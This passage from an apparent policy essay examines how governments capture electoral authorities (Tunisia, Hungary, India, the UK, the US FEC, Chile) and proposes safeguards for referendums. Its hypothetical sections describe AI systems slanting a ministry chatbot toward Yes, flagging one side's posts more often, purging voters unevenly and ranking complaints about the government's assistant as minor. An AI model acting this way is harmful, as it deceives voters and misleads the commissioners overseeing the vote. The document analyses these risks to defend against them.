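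A simpler rule would annul any vote in which the winner had committed a serious breach and the margin was below, say, two points. Nobody would need to estimate how many voters the breach had persuaded, and everyone would know the rule in advance. But a beneficiary with a powerful AI assistant would then have a reason to cheat more, to push its margin above the threshold. Another option, lowering the standard of proof for every challenger, would help a beneficiary that lost as much as it would help the No side.

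Courts can avoid the problem of causation if they act before polling day. To order the government to stop running a biased AI assistant, a judge has to find only that it breaks the rules, as the Irish Supreme Court did with the advertising, and doesn't need to know how many votes it would have changed. The Venice Commission wants people to be able to challenge violations as soon as they occur.

Annulment depends on somebody discovering the slant in time. The Commission suggests that the law let courts reconsider a confirmed result when important evidence emerges late. The Swiss ruling, in a tax dispute, came three years after the vote. The same delay could do more harm after a ratification vote, because the beneficiary might have used that time to appoint the judges who hear the case.

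## How electoral authorities are captured

A government that can choose its judges can often choose its electoral commissioners too. In 2022 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, replaced the members of the country's electoral authority about three months before a referendum on a constitution that would greatly enlarge his powers. Other governments have interfered less visibly, by giving an authority instructions or leaving its seats empty. A government could also mislead an authority through the software the authority uses.

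### Replacing the members

Saied amended the law on Tunisia's electoral authority (ISIE) by decree on 21 April 2022. He dismissed the existing members and named new ones in May, according to *Tunisia's Constitutional Referendum* (Akrimi, 2022). The referendum took place on 25 July, 95 days after the decree. Under the Revised Code, which the Venice Commission adopted that June, a change to an electoral commission's membership should not apply until a year after it is enacted.

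The Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the constitutional and legislative framework on the referendum*, published on 27 May 2022, concluded that Tunisia could not realistically expect to hold a credible and legitimate referendum on 25 July. Saied kept the date. Voters had 25 days to study the draft constitution, but on 8 July the government published 46 corrections, some of them substantive, which left 17 days to read the final version.

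Akrimi describes a campaign in which the president's supporters received more than their share of time on national television, staff in some government departments worked for a Yes vote, and campaigners used official cars. An electoral authority is supposed to stop such breaches of the duty of neutrality, but to do so the ISIE would have had to act against President Saied, who had appointed its members a few weeks earlier. The old commission might also have failed to stop them, but its members did not owe their seats to him.

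Voters approved the constitution by a very large majority, although most of the electorate did not vote. A result with so large a lead would stand under most legal tests for annulment, but it is much weaker evidence of what Tunisians would have chosen after a fair campaign.

Leaders with a large enough majority in parliament can capture an electoral authority through legislation, without using decrees. After 2010, Viktor Orbán used his two-thirds majority to pass a new Hungarian constitution and new electoral laws, which also changed how members of the National Election Commission were chosen. *Democracy in danger* (Hawley and Parrett-Jung, 2025), a report for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, collects what ODIHR's observers found afterwards. ODIHR called the commission partisan after the 2014 election. After the 2018 and 2022 elections, it criticised the commission for dismissing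 many complaints without properly considering them. An authority like this still receives complaints and issues decisions on time, so people can see its failure only by reading the decisions.

In India, the dispute is over who sits on the panel that selects election commissioners. The Election Commission of India has three members and runs elections for parliament, the state legislatures, the president and the vice-president. For decades the prime minister in effect chose the commissioners. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should recommend candidates until parliament passed a law on appointments. That December parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice on the panel with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates.

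If the panel decides by majority, replacing the chief justice with a minister means the opposition leader can only register dissent. The prime minister and the minister always have two of the three votes, whereas on the court's panel the opposition leader could outvote the prime minister by persuading the chief justice.

The panel made its first appointments just before the 2024 general election. One commissioner had retired in February and another resigned on 9 March, which left only the chief election commissioner. On 13 March the Supreme Court agreed to an urgent hearing on 15 March on whether to suspend the law. The president appointed two new commissioners on 14 March, the day before the hearing. The Supreme Court Observer's *Challenges to the Appointment of Election Commissioners Act, 2023* recounts that Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, the opposition's member of the panel, complained that he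 saw the shortlist only ten minutes before the meeting.

The court has still not decided whether the law is valid. On 23 September 2026 two judges disagreed about the government's request for a larger bench to hear the case. According to IANS's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026), Justice Dipankar Datta thought that earlier rulings had settled the principles, and said that a minister could not be expected to defy the prime minister who had nominated him. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma thought that no court had yet decided whether parliament could leave out a neutral selector.

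The government can reasonably argue that the chief justice's seat was not permanent. The 2023 ruling described its panel as temporary, and Datta accepted that the judges would have said so if they had meant the seat to be permanent. But it does not follow that parliament could give the seat to the government. Choudhury's *Supreme Court delivers split verdict on Centre's demand to send Election Commissioner* reports that Datta also said the commission must appear independent as well as be independent.

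Five judges are due to hear the case on 8 December 2026 (Mohanty, 2026, *SC forms 5-judge Constitution Bench to hear challenge to EC appointments law*). The first petition dates from January 2024. Even if the judges strike down the appointments law, commissioners chosen under it will have been in office for most of three years, including during a general election. In September, both judges criticised the court's delays in such cases.

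### Giving the authority instructions

In the United Kingdom, ministers gained influence over the Electoral Commission without changing its members. The Elections Act 2022 lets the government issue a Strategy and Policy Statement setting out its priorities for elections and the commission's role in achieving them. The commission must "have regard" to the Statement, which means it must consider the guidance but need not follow it. It must report each year on what it has done in response.

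The Conservative government that created the power argued that the commission needed to be more accountable and that some members of parliament had lost confidence in it. The commission had investigated the Conservatives' own spending in the 2015 election, and in 2020 the party's co-chair called for it to be reformed or abolished. Ministers also said that governments commonly set a policy framework for independent regulators. But Policy Exchange, a think tank that supports the power, found that ministers can set the strategy of fairly few public bodies.

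Critics included the commission and the Speaker's Committee, the members of parliament who oversee it. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, also objected. Its chair, Lord Evans, a former head of the security service MI5, compared the power to "giving a toddler a gun". ODIHR recommended a review of the Statement after observing the 2024 election.

The House of Lords secured some limits. A Statement cannot refer to the commission's enforcement work against a particular person, and parliament must approve the Statement. But a government with a majority can usually get that approval, and it can redirect the commission's work without naming anyone. For example, a government planning a referendum on longer parliamentary terms could issue a Statement that makes postal-vote fraud the main priority and asks the commission not to discourage public services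 from using AI. If the commission then moved eight of its ten analysts to postal votes, the remaining two would be too few to audit the government's chatbot during a campaign, even though the audit would still be allowed.

The commission warned parliament that a Statement could also lead to more legal challenges to its decisions. A campaign under investigation might argue that the commission had ignored the Statement, and even a weak case could delay a decision until after polling day.

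The only Statement so far dates from 29 February 2024. Hawley and Parrett-Jung say it required the commission to focus on using identity checks to tackle voter fraud, a problem for which critics saw little evidence. Labour voted against the Statement in opposition, but in government decided to keep the power to issue one and write its own. In a December 2025 reply to the UK Parliament petition *Restore the Electoral Commission's Independence*, the government said the commission would remain operationally independent and still decide its own strategic priorities.

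That reply makes the Statement sound harmless but leaves its purpose unclear. Policy Exchange offers a better defence by arguing that ministers answer to voters for public policy and regulators do not. This argument works for a water regulator but works badly for an electoral authority, because voters can hold ministers to account only if the vote is fair, and the authority's job is to make sure it is.

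Labour changed its mind again in March 2026, when the minister Steve Reed told the House of Commons that the government would repeal the power in full, as Wright (2026) reported in *Big win as government commits to restoring independence of Electoral Commission*. Clause 78 of the Representation of the People Bill would repeal it. In a letter of 13 November, *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*, Unlock Democracy asked peers to support the clause because Baroness Finn had given notice that she would oppose it. The power remains law for now. On 26 November the bill was still before the Lords, and peers expected several more weeks of detailed scrutiny, according to Picton and Hawley (2026), in *Loose ends*.

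Even after repeal, the governing party could still influence the commission through the Speaker's Committee, which examines the commission's budget and oversees the appointment of commissioners. Nothing in the law stops the governing party from holding a majority on the committee, and it did so in two parliamentary sessions between 2019 and 2021. The government held half the seats when Hawley and Parrett-Jung wrote.

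### Leaving seats empty

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost most of its powers because too few members were left to use them. The FEC enforces the law on money in federal elections, while the states run the voting. It has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and it needs four votes to make a decision.

One Republican member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) resigned in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum* reported that President Donald Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, in February and that she disputed the dismissal. Another Republican left at the end of April, leaving three commissioners, and a fourth departure in October left two, both Democrats. Three of the four who left had resigned, but only the president can nominate replacements, and Trump named none for more than nine months.

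Without a quorum, the FEC cannot open investigations, impose fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a federal court that it had no authority to argue the merits of a case against it. The commission can still receive and publish campaign finance reports, but it cannot punish a campaign that files a false one.

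Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 11 February 2026, according to the LobbyComply Blog (2026). On 30 April, a year after the FEC lost its quorum, its chair was still urging the Senate to act on the nominations (Broussard, 2026, *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*). Confirming both nominees would give the commission the four members needed for a quorum. Every decision would then need all four votes, so any one member could block it. The FEC had often deadlocked along party lines even when all six seats were filled.

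Trump also claimed authority over how the commission uses its powers. His executive order of February 2025 brought independent agencies under presidential control and named the FEC. The Democrats challenged the order and lost because they could not yet offer concrete evidence that it had damaged the commission's independence. Courts have good reasons to avoid ruling on harm that may never happen, but in a ratification vote the evidence might not appear until whoever benefited from the harm had won.

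Leaving seats on an electoral commission vacant is easier to defend in public than dismissing commissioners, because the government can blame a slow parliament and does not have to appoint an obvious ally. An empty commission cannot object to a referendum, so vacancies help the government where the law lets the vote proceed unless the commission objects. But they block the government's own referendum if the commission must first approve the question.

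A government that planned ahead could take advantage of this difference. Suppose the electoral commission in the invented country needs five of its seven members for a quorum, three members' terms end four months before the referendum, and the government nominates no replacements. Permanent staff can still print the ballots and add up the results, so the referendum takes place on time. But only the commissioners can order a ministry to hand over its AI assistant's records, and the four who remain are too few to do so.

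### Relying on the beneficiary's technology

An electoral authority can keep its members, budget and legal powers and still be captured if someone who stands to gain from a vote supplies its tools. A company usually cannot appoint or dismiss the authority's members, but it can sell the authority software or run its computer systems. For a company with a stake in the vote, this may be the easiest way to influence the authority.

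Some dependence on outsiders is hard to avoid. A Home Office unit helped with the UK Electoral Commission's deepfake trial, and there is no sign that it favoured anyone. But analysts reviewed only the posts that the software flagged, which a dishonest supplier could exploit.

Suppose an electoral commission uses a screening tool from the government during a referendum campaign. Each side publishes 500 seriously misleading posts. The tool flags 90 per cent of the No side's and 30 per cent of the Yes side's, so the commission's analysts see 450 posts from the No side and 150 from the Yes side. They judge each one fairly and order the removal of all 600. The No side loses three times as many posts as the Yes side, although both misled voters equally often.

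The commissioners would probably conclude that the No campaign was less honest. A public register of removal orders would support that conclusion, because every order in it would be justified. The supplier could also report, truthfully, that its tool had caught 60 per cent of misleading posts. Only someone who measured the catch rate for each side separately would see the bias.

Capture can be unintentional. A screening model learns from examples that people have labelled. If a ministry labelled most of them, and its staff noticed their opponents' falsehoods more readily than their own, the model could learn the same bias.

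Data can mislead an authority as well. An electoral commission may use a model and interior ministry records to find duplicate entries and dead people on the voters' register. In the invented country, suppose that half of the 10 million registered voters live in areas that vote 70–30 for Yes, and half in areas that vote 70–30 for No. The ministry's records are poorer in the No areas, so the model wrongly removes 3 per cent of voters there (150,000 people), compared with 1 per cent in the Yes areas (50,000 people).

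At 60 per cent turnout, 120,000 of these people would have voted. Yes would have lost 48,000 votes and No 72,000, a net gain of 24,000 for Yes. That would not have decided the invented referendum, which Yes won by 180,000, but it would have been more than enough to decide one as close as Ireland's divorce referendum, where the margin was about 9,000. The commission would have removed these voters itself, and there would have been no slanted message for anyone to find.

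Whoever runs the computers that store an electoral authority's files may be able to read them. An authority that wants to test the government's chatbot for bias needs to keep its questions secret. If its staff write them on a document system that the government hosts, the government could read them in time to prepare fair answers. The authority could then collect thousands of answers, analyse them correctly and find no bias. Lodging a sealed copy of the questions with a court would not help, because the government would already have read them.

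A host could also interrupt the service, for example by taking the authority's complaints system offline during the last weekend of the campaign and calling it maintenance. Voters would file fewer complaints, and the authority might take that as a sign that the campaign had been clean.

Dependence on an AI assistant is hardest to notice when staff use it for ordinary office work. An authority with 9,000 complaints might ask an AI model to summarise them and rank them by seriousness, and the commissioners might read only the first 200. They would still make every decision themselves, but the model's ranking would determine which complaints they considered. If it ranked complaints about the government's own assistant as minor, the commissioners might never learn that the authority had received 300 of them.

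These examples are hypothetical, and there seems to be no public case of a beneficiary deliberately misleading an electoral authority through its software. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt would be hard to discover, and the conditions that would allow one are fairly common. An authority that is short of money, as Elections Alberta was during its referendum, may find it difficult to refuse free software from a ministry. An independent supplier may also get most of its income from government contracts, which may give the government influence over it.

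### Does independence make votes fairer?

It is difficult to measure how much an electoral authority's independence improves the fairness of votes, though it seems obvious that it should help. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects expert ratings of political institutions, provides one of the main measures of independence. Its experts rate, from 0 to 4, whether an electoral authority has enough autonomy from the government to apply election law impartially in national elections.

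The United Kingdom's score fell from 3.74 in 2020 to 3.12 in 2024, and its world ranking fell from 15th to 49th. Hawley and Parrett-Jung attribute this to the power to issue a Statement. The timing gives this some support, because the decline steepened after the government announced the power in 2021. But the ranking reached its lowest point, 52nd, in 2023, before any Statement existed, so the experts cannot have been reacting to how the commission behaved under one. They may have marked the country down for the new law itself, or for other electoral changes in the same period, including compulsory voter identification.

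The rankings also exaggerate small differences. In 2024 the United Kingdom scored about the same as Ghana (3.15), Nepal (3.14) and Croatia (3.12). The scores come from experts' judgements on a five-point scale, so a gap of a few hundredths of a point means very little.

A comparison with similar countries shows why legal independence is a poor substitute for independence in practice. The scores below are from 2020, before the United Kingdom introduced its new power. The legal details come from Hawley and Parrett-Jung's review.

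| Country | V-Dem autonomy score, 2020 | Can ministers direct the authority's strategy? | Does the law explicitly call it independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.95 | No | No |
| New Zealand | 3.88 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 3.74 | Since 2022 | No |
| Canada | 3.66 | No | Yes |

Of the four countries, Australia scored highest although its law does not explicitly guarantee independence, and Canada scored lowest although its law does. Experts can therefore regard an authority as highly autonomous even when its law never mentions independence, presumably because they judge its conduct. Four countries are far too few to show that legal guarantees are useless.

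The main difficulty is that secure democracies are more likely both to create independent authorities and to hold fair elections, and comparing more countries does not remove it. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 are secure democracies, where 90 per cent of elections are fair, and 50 are not, where 30 per cent are fair. These rates are the same whoever runs the elections. Forty of the secure democracies have independent authorities, but only ten of the other countries do. If every country holds the same number of elections, 78 per cent of those run by independent authorities are fair, compared with 42 per cent of the rest, even though the authorities have no effect.

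| | Countries with an independent authority | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Secure democracies with fair elections | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Other countries with fair elections | 3 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| All countries with fair elections | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

The authorities made no difference in this example, but a researcher who looked only at the totals would find a gap of 36 percentage points and might credit them with it. The researcher could instead compare secure democracies only with one another, but would need a good measure of how secure each democracy was, and that measure might depend on whether the country had an independent authority.

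A study of legal models could also make the opposite error and find that independence has no effect, even if real independence matters a great deal. Governments with a history of fraud may set up formally independent authorities to satisfy foreign donors or calm the opposition, while Denmark, with its long habit of neutral administration, leaves elections to the executive.

Measuring independence in practice avoids that problem but creates another. Experts who have just watched a fraudulent election are likely to conclude that the authority was not autonomous. If the same people, or people who read the same news, then rate the quality of the election, the two scores will be correlated partly because both reflect the same opinion.

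Changes within one country can provide better evidence if the government did not choose them. The panel that India's Supreme Court imposed on a reluctant executive in 2023 might have been a useful test, but Parliament replaced it within ten months.

Even a reliable average would be of limited use for a ratification vote. In most national elections, no beneficiary controls the authority, the rules and the AI systems voters use, so the average could understate how much independence matters when one does. The V-Dem question also concerns freedom from government. A commission with honest members and a biased screening tool could score close to 4, because the experts rating it would know no more about the tool than the commissioners do.

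## Ways to protect an authority from capture

Nobody has yet measured how much an independent authority improves a ratification vote, so the practical way to judge a protection is to ask which known method of capture it would have stopped and what drawbacks it would have had. No single rule deals with every threat. Tunisia's president replaced the commissioners, the US Federal Election Commission ran short of members, and a biased screening tool could mislead honest commissioners.

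### Choosing members and keeping them

A government that appoints commissioners after deciding to hold a referendum can pick people who already favour the proposal. The law could bar appointments in the year before a vote and keep sitting members in place until the result is final. Such a law would have ruled out Tunisia's new commission, though a president who governs by decree might have changed this law as well. It would also prevent anyone from adding a member whose expertise the vote turns out to need, such as a specialist in AI, so the commission must be free to hire staff.

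A government that plans ahead can appoint its allies to the authority earlier, but staggered terms slow it down. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one leaves each year, a new government needs five years to appoint a majority and seven to fill seven seats. But leaders who call votes on extending their rule tend to have been in power for a long time already, and after nine years they will have appointed every member.

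Requiring the opposition's consent to appointments works however long the government has been in office. The opposition needs a real veto, unlike its leader's single vote on India's selection panel. Newer constitutions in the global South, including those of South Africa, Kenya, Nepal and Sri Lanka, often give opposition parties a significant say in such appointments. Sri Lanka created a council to choose the members of its watchdog bodies, but the council did not last long. A veto can leave seats empty, and two large parties can divide the seats between them and shut out everyone else. Letting members stay until their successors arrive keeps the commission working, but it gives whichever side likes the present members a reason to stall, and other ways of breaking a deadlock probably create similar incentives.

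If only a court can remove a commissioner, a president cannot dismiss one for an unwelcome decision. But an incompetent commissioner may stay in office for months while the case proceeds. The rule also depends on the court being independent. Bangladesh relied on judges even more heavily for a brief period, when a chief justice formed an interim government to oversee elections. This takes control of the election away from the governing party, but it gives parties much more reason to fight over who becomes chief justice.

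### Money, legal rank and a safe default

Elections Alberta had to run a referendum before politicians had approved most of the money. An automatic payment from the treasury on the day the government calls a vote would remove the pressure this creates. Parliament would lose some control over spending but could have the accounts audited afterwards.

Constitutional status stops a government from abolishing or weakening the authority by ordinary law, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. South Africa's constitution lists its electoral commission among the institutions that support democracy. Countries without an entrenched constitution can offer only weaker protection. Hawley and Parrett-Jung recommended that the United Kingdom write the Electoral Commission's independence into statute, bar the government from holding a majority on the committee that oversees it, and add at least two lay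 members to represent ordinary voters. A later parliament could repeal these protections by a simple majority, though it would have to do so in public.

The law also needs to specify what happens if the authority fails to act. It could bar a beneficiary from gaining new power until the authority certifies a Yes vote. A No vote would need no certificate because it changes nothing. A government that left seats on the authority empty would then be blocking the extension of its own power. This rule can delay a genuine Yes, so a court should be able to certify the result if the authority has not decided within, say, 30 days.

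### How many votes should a decision need?

Suppose a commission has nine members, and each has a 0.3 chance of serving the beneficiary, independently of the others. The figure of 0.3 is invented. The chance that exactly k members are captured is

P(k) = [9! ÷ (k! × (9 − k)!)] × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ

Adding the results for five to nine members gives a 9.9 per cent chance of a captured majority. The table shows how the risks change with the number of votes required.

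| Votes needed | Chance that captured members can pass a decision alone | Chance that they can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.04% | 80% |

The right number of votes to require depends on what the beneficiary wants from the decision. Here the beneficiary wants the commission to certify a Yes, so requiring seven votes for certification is a good rule. However, if opponents of the proposal were as likely to capture members as the beneficiary, they would have a 54 per cent chance of holding the three seats needed to block a genuine Yes. A court should be able to step in for this reason.

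By contrast, the beneficiary gains if the authority does not order an operator to hand over a chatbot's records. If any three members could issue the order, the beneficiary would need to capture seven to stop them, which has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening. Three members could abuse this power to harass an operator, but a judge could reject a frivolous order, and an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than an unjustified extension of power. The Revised Code's general preference for consensus or a qualified majority does not distinguish between these cases.

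### One appointer or one adviser

These figures hold only if the members are independent of one another, so adding seats does little good unless somebody new fills them. If one person appoints all nine members, and there is a 30 per cent chance that this person chooses only loyalists, each member still has a 30 per cent chance of being captured. But the chance of seven captured members rises from 0.4 per cent to 30 per cent, about 70 times as high. If three independent appointers choose three members each, and each appointer carries the same risk, the chance of seven captured members is 2.7 per cent and the chance of a captured majority is 21.6 per cent.

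A shared AI adviser has a similar effect, even on members whom nobody has bribed or threatened. Suppose all nine commissioners read the same model's summaries of the evidence, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the beneficiary controls the model. If so, each commissioner has an 80 per cent chance of siding with the beneficiary. Otherwise, each has the usual 30 per cent chance. The average risk per member rises only from 30 to 35 per cent, but the chance that at least seven side with the beneficiary rises from 0.4 to 7.8 per cent. If nine members each had an independent 35 per cent risk, that chance would be only 1.1 per cent, so most of the increase comes from sharing the adviser. The commission could reduce this risk by having three members read the original documents while the other six use the summaries.

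Foreign members are useful for the same reason as extra appointers, provided that an outside body chooses them. If three of the nine members come from abroad and each has a 0.05 chance of capture, while the other six each keep a 0.3 chance, the chance of a captured majority falls from 9.9 to 2.1 per cent. The 0.05 figure is an assumption, and it would be too low if the foreigners' own governments wanted a particular result. Foreign members also leave the country eventually, and a government can campaign against them as outsiders. Even an all-foreign commission would rely on local police to protect polling stations and on the local government to accept the result.

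### Chile in 1980 and 1988

Chile voted on Augusto Pinochet's power in 1980 and again in 1988. In the first vote, in September 1980, voters had to give a single answer on a new constitution, a long transition to civilian rule and eight more years of Pinochet as president. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985) describes how the vote was run. The government had destroyed the electoral rolls in 1974, so people could vote anywhere with an identity card. Mayors appointed by the president chose the polling officers and added up the local results, and blank ballots counted as Yes.

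In 1978, while defending an improvised vote, Pinochet said that a plebiscite required electoral rolls and an electoral law. In 1979, Fernando Matthei, the air force commander and a member of the ruling junta, said that a plebiscite without full debate and information would be "a farce".

The official result was 67 per cent for Yes. Patricio Aylwin, a former president of the Senate, and 46 others complained of stuffed ballot boxes and improperly appointed polling officers, among other things. The body that tallied the national vote rejected the complaint, partly because it had no authority to decide such matters and no rules for doing so. The Inter-American Commission could not verify the individual allegations, but it found that the conditions seriously damaged the vote's credibility.

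The 1980 constitution required another plebiscite on a candidate of the junta's choice, and the junta chose Pinochet. Chileans voted on 5 October 1988.

| | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Register | None | Over 92 per cent of those eligible |
| Electoral court | None | In place before the vote |
| Opposition | Parties dissolved | 16 parties in a joint No campaign |
| Television | Little access for opponents | 15 free minutes a day for each side |
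| Independent count | No organised count | Two |
| Official result | 67% Yes | Nearly 56% No |

Chile's voter register made fraud easier to see in the 1988 referendum. Swissinfo's *What Chile’s 1988 referendum can teach democrats today* reports that in 1980 some municipalities recorded far more voters than eligible citizens. In 1988 each polling table had a voter list, so surplus votes would have stood out. Matilde Mercado Girard, who volunteered for the opposition at 16, recalls that every new registration reduced the share of the vote that Pinochet could manipulate.

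Chile had an electoral court for its 1988 plebiscite because the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1985 that one had to be ready by then. Under the military government's draft law, the electoral court would have started work only with the first congressional election, after the plebiscite. In April 1988 the Tribunal also objected to parts of the voting law and told the government to guarantee both sides equal publicity. The legal scholar Verdugo starts from the common view that constitutional courts seldom challenge authoritarian governments, and asks why this government obeyed. Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, disputes the belief that a dictatorship's own constitution never binds it.

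The Tribunal's membership rules may have helped protect it from capture. According to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Tribunal*, its seven members served staggered eight-year terms. The Supreme Court chose three, the National Security Council two, and the president and the Senate one each. These appointers were hardly neutral under a military government, but the president did not choose every member, and the Tribunal ruled against the government twice.

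Chile's electoral court did little to settle the result on the night of the 1988 plebiscite. The Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones' *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988) records that three Supreme Court judges and a lawyer were still meeting twice a day on 4 November, a month after the government had conceded. The court probably helped mainly because officials knew beforehand that it would review their figures.

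On the night, the independent counts mattered more. Merloe, in *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship*, describes how the No campaign planned to put watchers at all 22,247 polling tables and collect copies of the official results. A separate non-partisan committee sampled about a tenth of the tables. Even if the No share varied between tables with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a random sample of 2,200 would have estimated the national share to within about 0.6 points. No won by about 12 points, so the sample was more than large enough to identify the winner.

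Early on the evening of Chile's 1988 plebiscite, the government put Yes ahead by 51.3 per cent to 46.5, while the opposition put No ahead by 62 to 37, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Both Sides Say They’re Ahead in Chilean Vote* (1988). Then the official count stalled. Because independent figures existed, Pinochet's allies could find out that he had lost. Merloe, who advises the National Democratic Institute, reports that the leader of a right-wing party that had campaigned for Yes told military officers that his party would not support a fraud. The institute, an American organisation, helped the No campaign and sent observers, so the account may overstate what foreigners contributed. *The Chilean Plebiscite* (1988), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Santiago, suggests that the official procedures were already fairly good, since the opposition largely accepted them and the embassy expected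 any fraud to matter only if the result was extremely close.

Pinochet still tried to stay in power. At a meeting at about one in the morning, he asked the junta to sign a document giving him emergency powers, according to declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Matthei refused, telling him that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost, and the others refused too. Matthei had already told reporters that the No side had won (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

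In Chile's 1988 plebiscite, the split within the junta was probably decisive, though its other members would have found it harder to refuse Pinochet if nobody had known the real figures. The opposition also ran a parallel count in Venezuela's 2024 election, but Nicolás Maduro's government still claimed victory. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that accurate figures help most when powerful people inside the regime are willing to act on them. Chile's constitution also made defeat easier to accept by setting out in advance what would happen next. Pinochet remained president until March 1990, after an open election, and head of the army until 1998.

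Like a recount, a parallel count can expose a false total, but not an AI assistant that misled people before they voted. The nearest equivalent for detecting that would be for both campaigns to collect voters' conversations with the assistant and compare them with the operator's logs.

### Protections against control through AI

An authority's most basic protection is not to rely on the beneficiary's systems. It should have its own document storage and email, and its screening software should come from a supplier with no stake in the vote. Few authorities could build their own model, but many could run an existing one on computers they control.

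A second tool from a different supplier can also expose bias in the first. In the earlier example of a biased screening tool, the government's software caught 450 of the No side's 500 misleading posts but only 150 of the Yes side's 500. Suppose the commission adds a tool that catches 80 per cent of both, and that the two tools' misses are unrelated. Together they find 490 of the No side's posts and 430 of the Yes side's. Of the posts the first tool missed, the second finds 280 from the Yes side but only 40 from the No side. The commissioners would know from a gap that large which tool to investigate. Two tools trained on the same examples would be less useful, because they might miss the same posts.

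Auditors are safer from capture if the authority chooses them and a levy funds them. An annual levy of $0.10 per user on large assistants would raise $240,000 from an assistant with 2.4 million users. The operator would pay before the audit began, so it could not withhold the fee after a bad report. For a ministry's assistant, the treasury should pay automatically. If the beneficiary has captured the authority, the two campaigns should appoint the auditors instead.

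Preserved logs help only if the beneficiary cannot alter them. A government could also search them to identify people who supported a No vote. The operator could send encrypted copies to an independent archive, with the decryption key split between a court and the authority so that neither could read the conversations alone. The archive would delete the copies once the period for challenging the result had passed.

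A freeze would bar changes to a model, its instructions or a feed's ranking from, say, 60 days before the vote. That would stop an operator from passing an audit and then adding a slant. It would also lock in any existing slant, so auditors would have to test the system before the freeze began. The operator would still need to fix security faults and factual errors, and the auditors could test each repaired version before its release. A frozen chatbot that searches the web will still change its answers as the web changes, and a frozen feed that rewards engagement may swing towards whichever side becomes more popular. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks would have to run an older version in one country for two months, which is inconvenient but possible.

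| Protection | Present status |
|---|---|
| No reliance on the beneficiary's systems | Proposal. The 2024 Declaration recommends audits of authorities' technology, but does not exclude suppliers with a stake in the vote |
| Auditors chosen by the authority and paid by levy | Proposal. California has legal standards for independent audits, and the White House accord lets companies hire their own auditors |
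| Preserved logs | Partly law. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but the EU has moved to postpone those duties to December 2027, and a general assistant may escape them |
| A freeze during the campaign | Proposal |

### Who guards the guardians?

These designs address a conflict of interest, since a parliamentary majority that writes electoral law or a government that runs the vote can influence whether it stays in power. Tushnet (2018), in *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, argues that a constitution therefore has to provide for its own protection, as well as for making, applying and interpreting law. Constitutional courts provide some of this protection, as do agencies that deal with elections and corruption. A commission that answers to nobody is free to be partisan, however, and Tushnet uses a South African corruption inquiry to argue that such bodies need both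 independence from politicians and some accountability to them.

The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan calls these bodies "guarantor institutions" and explains when a country needs one. Some constitutional rules need little enforcement because powerful people already want to follow them. Governments, for example, usually want to keep order in the streets. But when a rule requires a government to risk losing power, the people best able to break it also have the strongest reason to do so. Courts can declare that somebody has broken such a rule, but they cannot count ballots or train polling staff. A guarantor therefore needs practical capacity as well as legal authority, and the constitution should protect both the rule and the body that enforces it. Otherwise, a government can leave the rule in place but deny the enforcer the resources it needs.

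Khaitan's distinction between declaring and doing shows a weakness in most electoral authorities' powers over AI. A commission can only declare if it can announce that a chatbot is biased but cannot obtain the chatbot's records or give voters another source of answers. In *The Indian Constitution through the Lens of Power*, Bhatia (2023) applies the idea of guarantors to India and finds gaps in the constitution's text that let the executive gain power at the guarantors' expense.

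Critics of both theories can ask who guards the guarantor, since a court that guards the commission must itself be guarded, and so on without end. Tushnet's later book, *The New Fourth Branch* (2021), concedes much of this objection. It finds that protective institutions sometimes fail and sometimes undermine democracy themselves, and it warns against placing too much hope in any of them.

The problem of who guards the guardians is serious when each guardian answers only to the next and the last answers to nobody. It is less serious when the guardians check one another in a circle. The commission can report the government's assistant to a court, the court can remove a commissioner, the opposition can veto a judge, and voters can remove the opposition from parliament. Someone who would benefit from capture then has to capture several bodies at about the same time. If four bodies each have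 a 30 per cent chance of capture, the chance of losing all four is 0.8 per cent when they are independent, but 30 per cent if one person appoints them all and they are captured together. A circle therefore reduces the problem only if different people choose its members.

*We the Fourth Branch*, a chapter about the protests against Israel's judicial overhaul, raises the idea that the people themselves can act as an institution protecting democracy, which would be another way to end the regress. Chile gives this some support, since volunteers there produced the figures that the junta could not ignore. But people can resist capture only if they know about it. If most of them learn about the commission's capture from the beneficiary's own AI assistant, this safeguard depends on the system it is supposed to guard against.

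### The invented country with these protections

In the invented country, the government filled all seven seats on the electoral commission two years before the vote. With staggered seven-year terms and one vacancy a year, it could have filled only two in that time, and needing the opposition's consent would have made it hard to choose loyalists even for those. Any three commissioners could have required the ministry to hand over the assistant's instructions. Auditors would then have found the instruction to favour Yes, and once the ministry had removed it, the freeze would have prevented the ministry from restoring it.

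If the ministry had refused to cooperate, the commission could have withheld certification. The government's term would have ended on its original date unless a court certified the Yes result, so the government would have had more to lose by hiding the records than by handing them over. The protections might still have failed if three honest commissioners had no reason to suspect the assistant, or if the court had sided with the government within 30 days.

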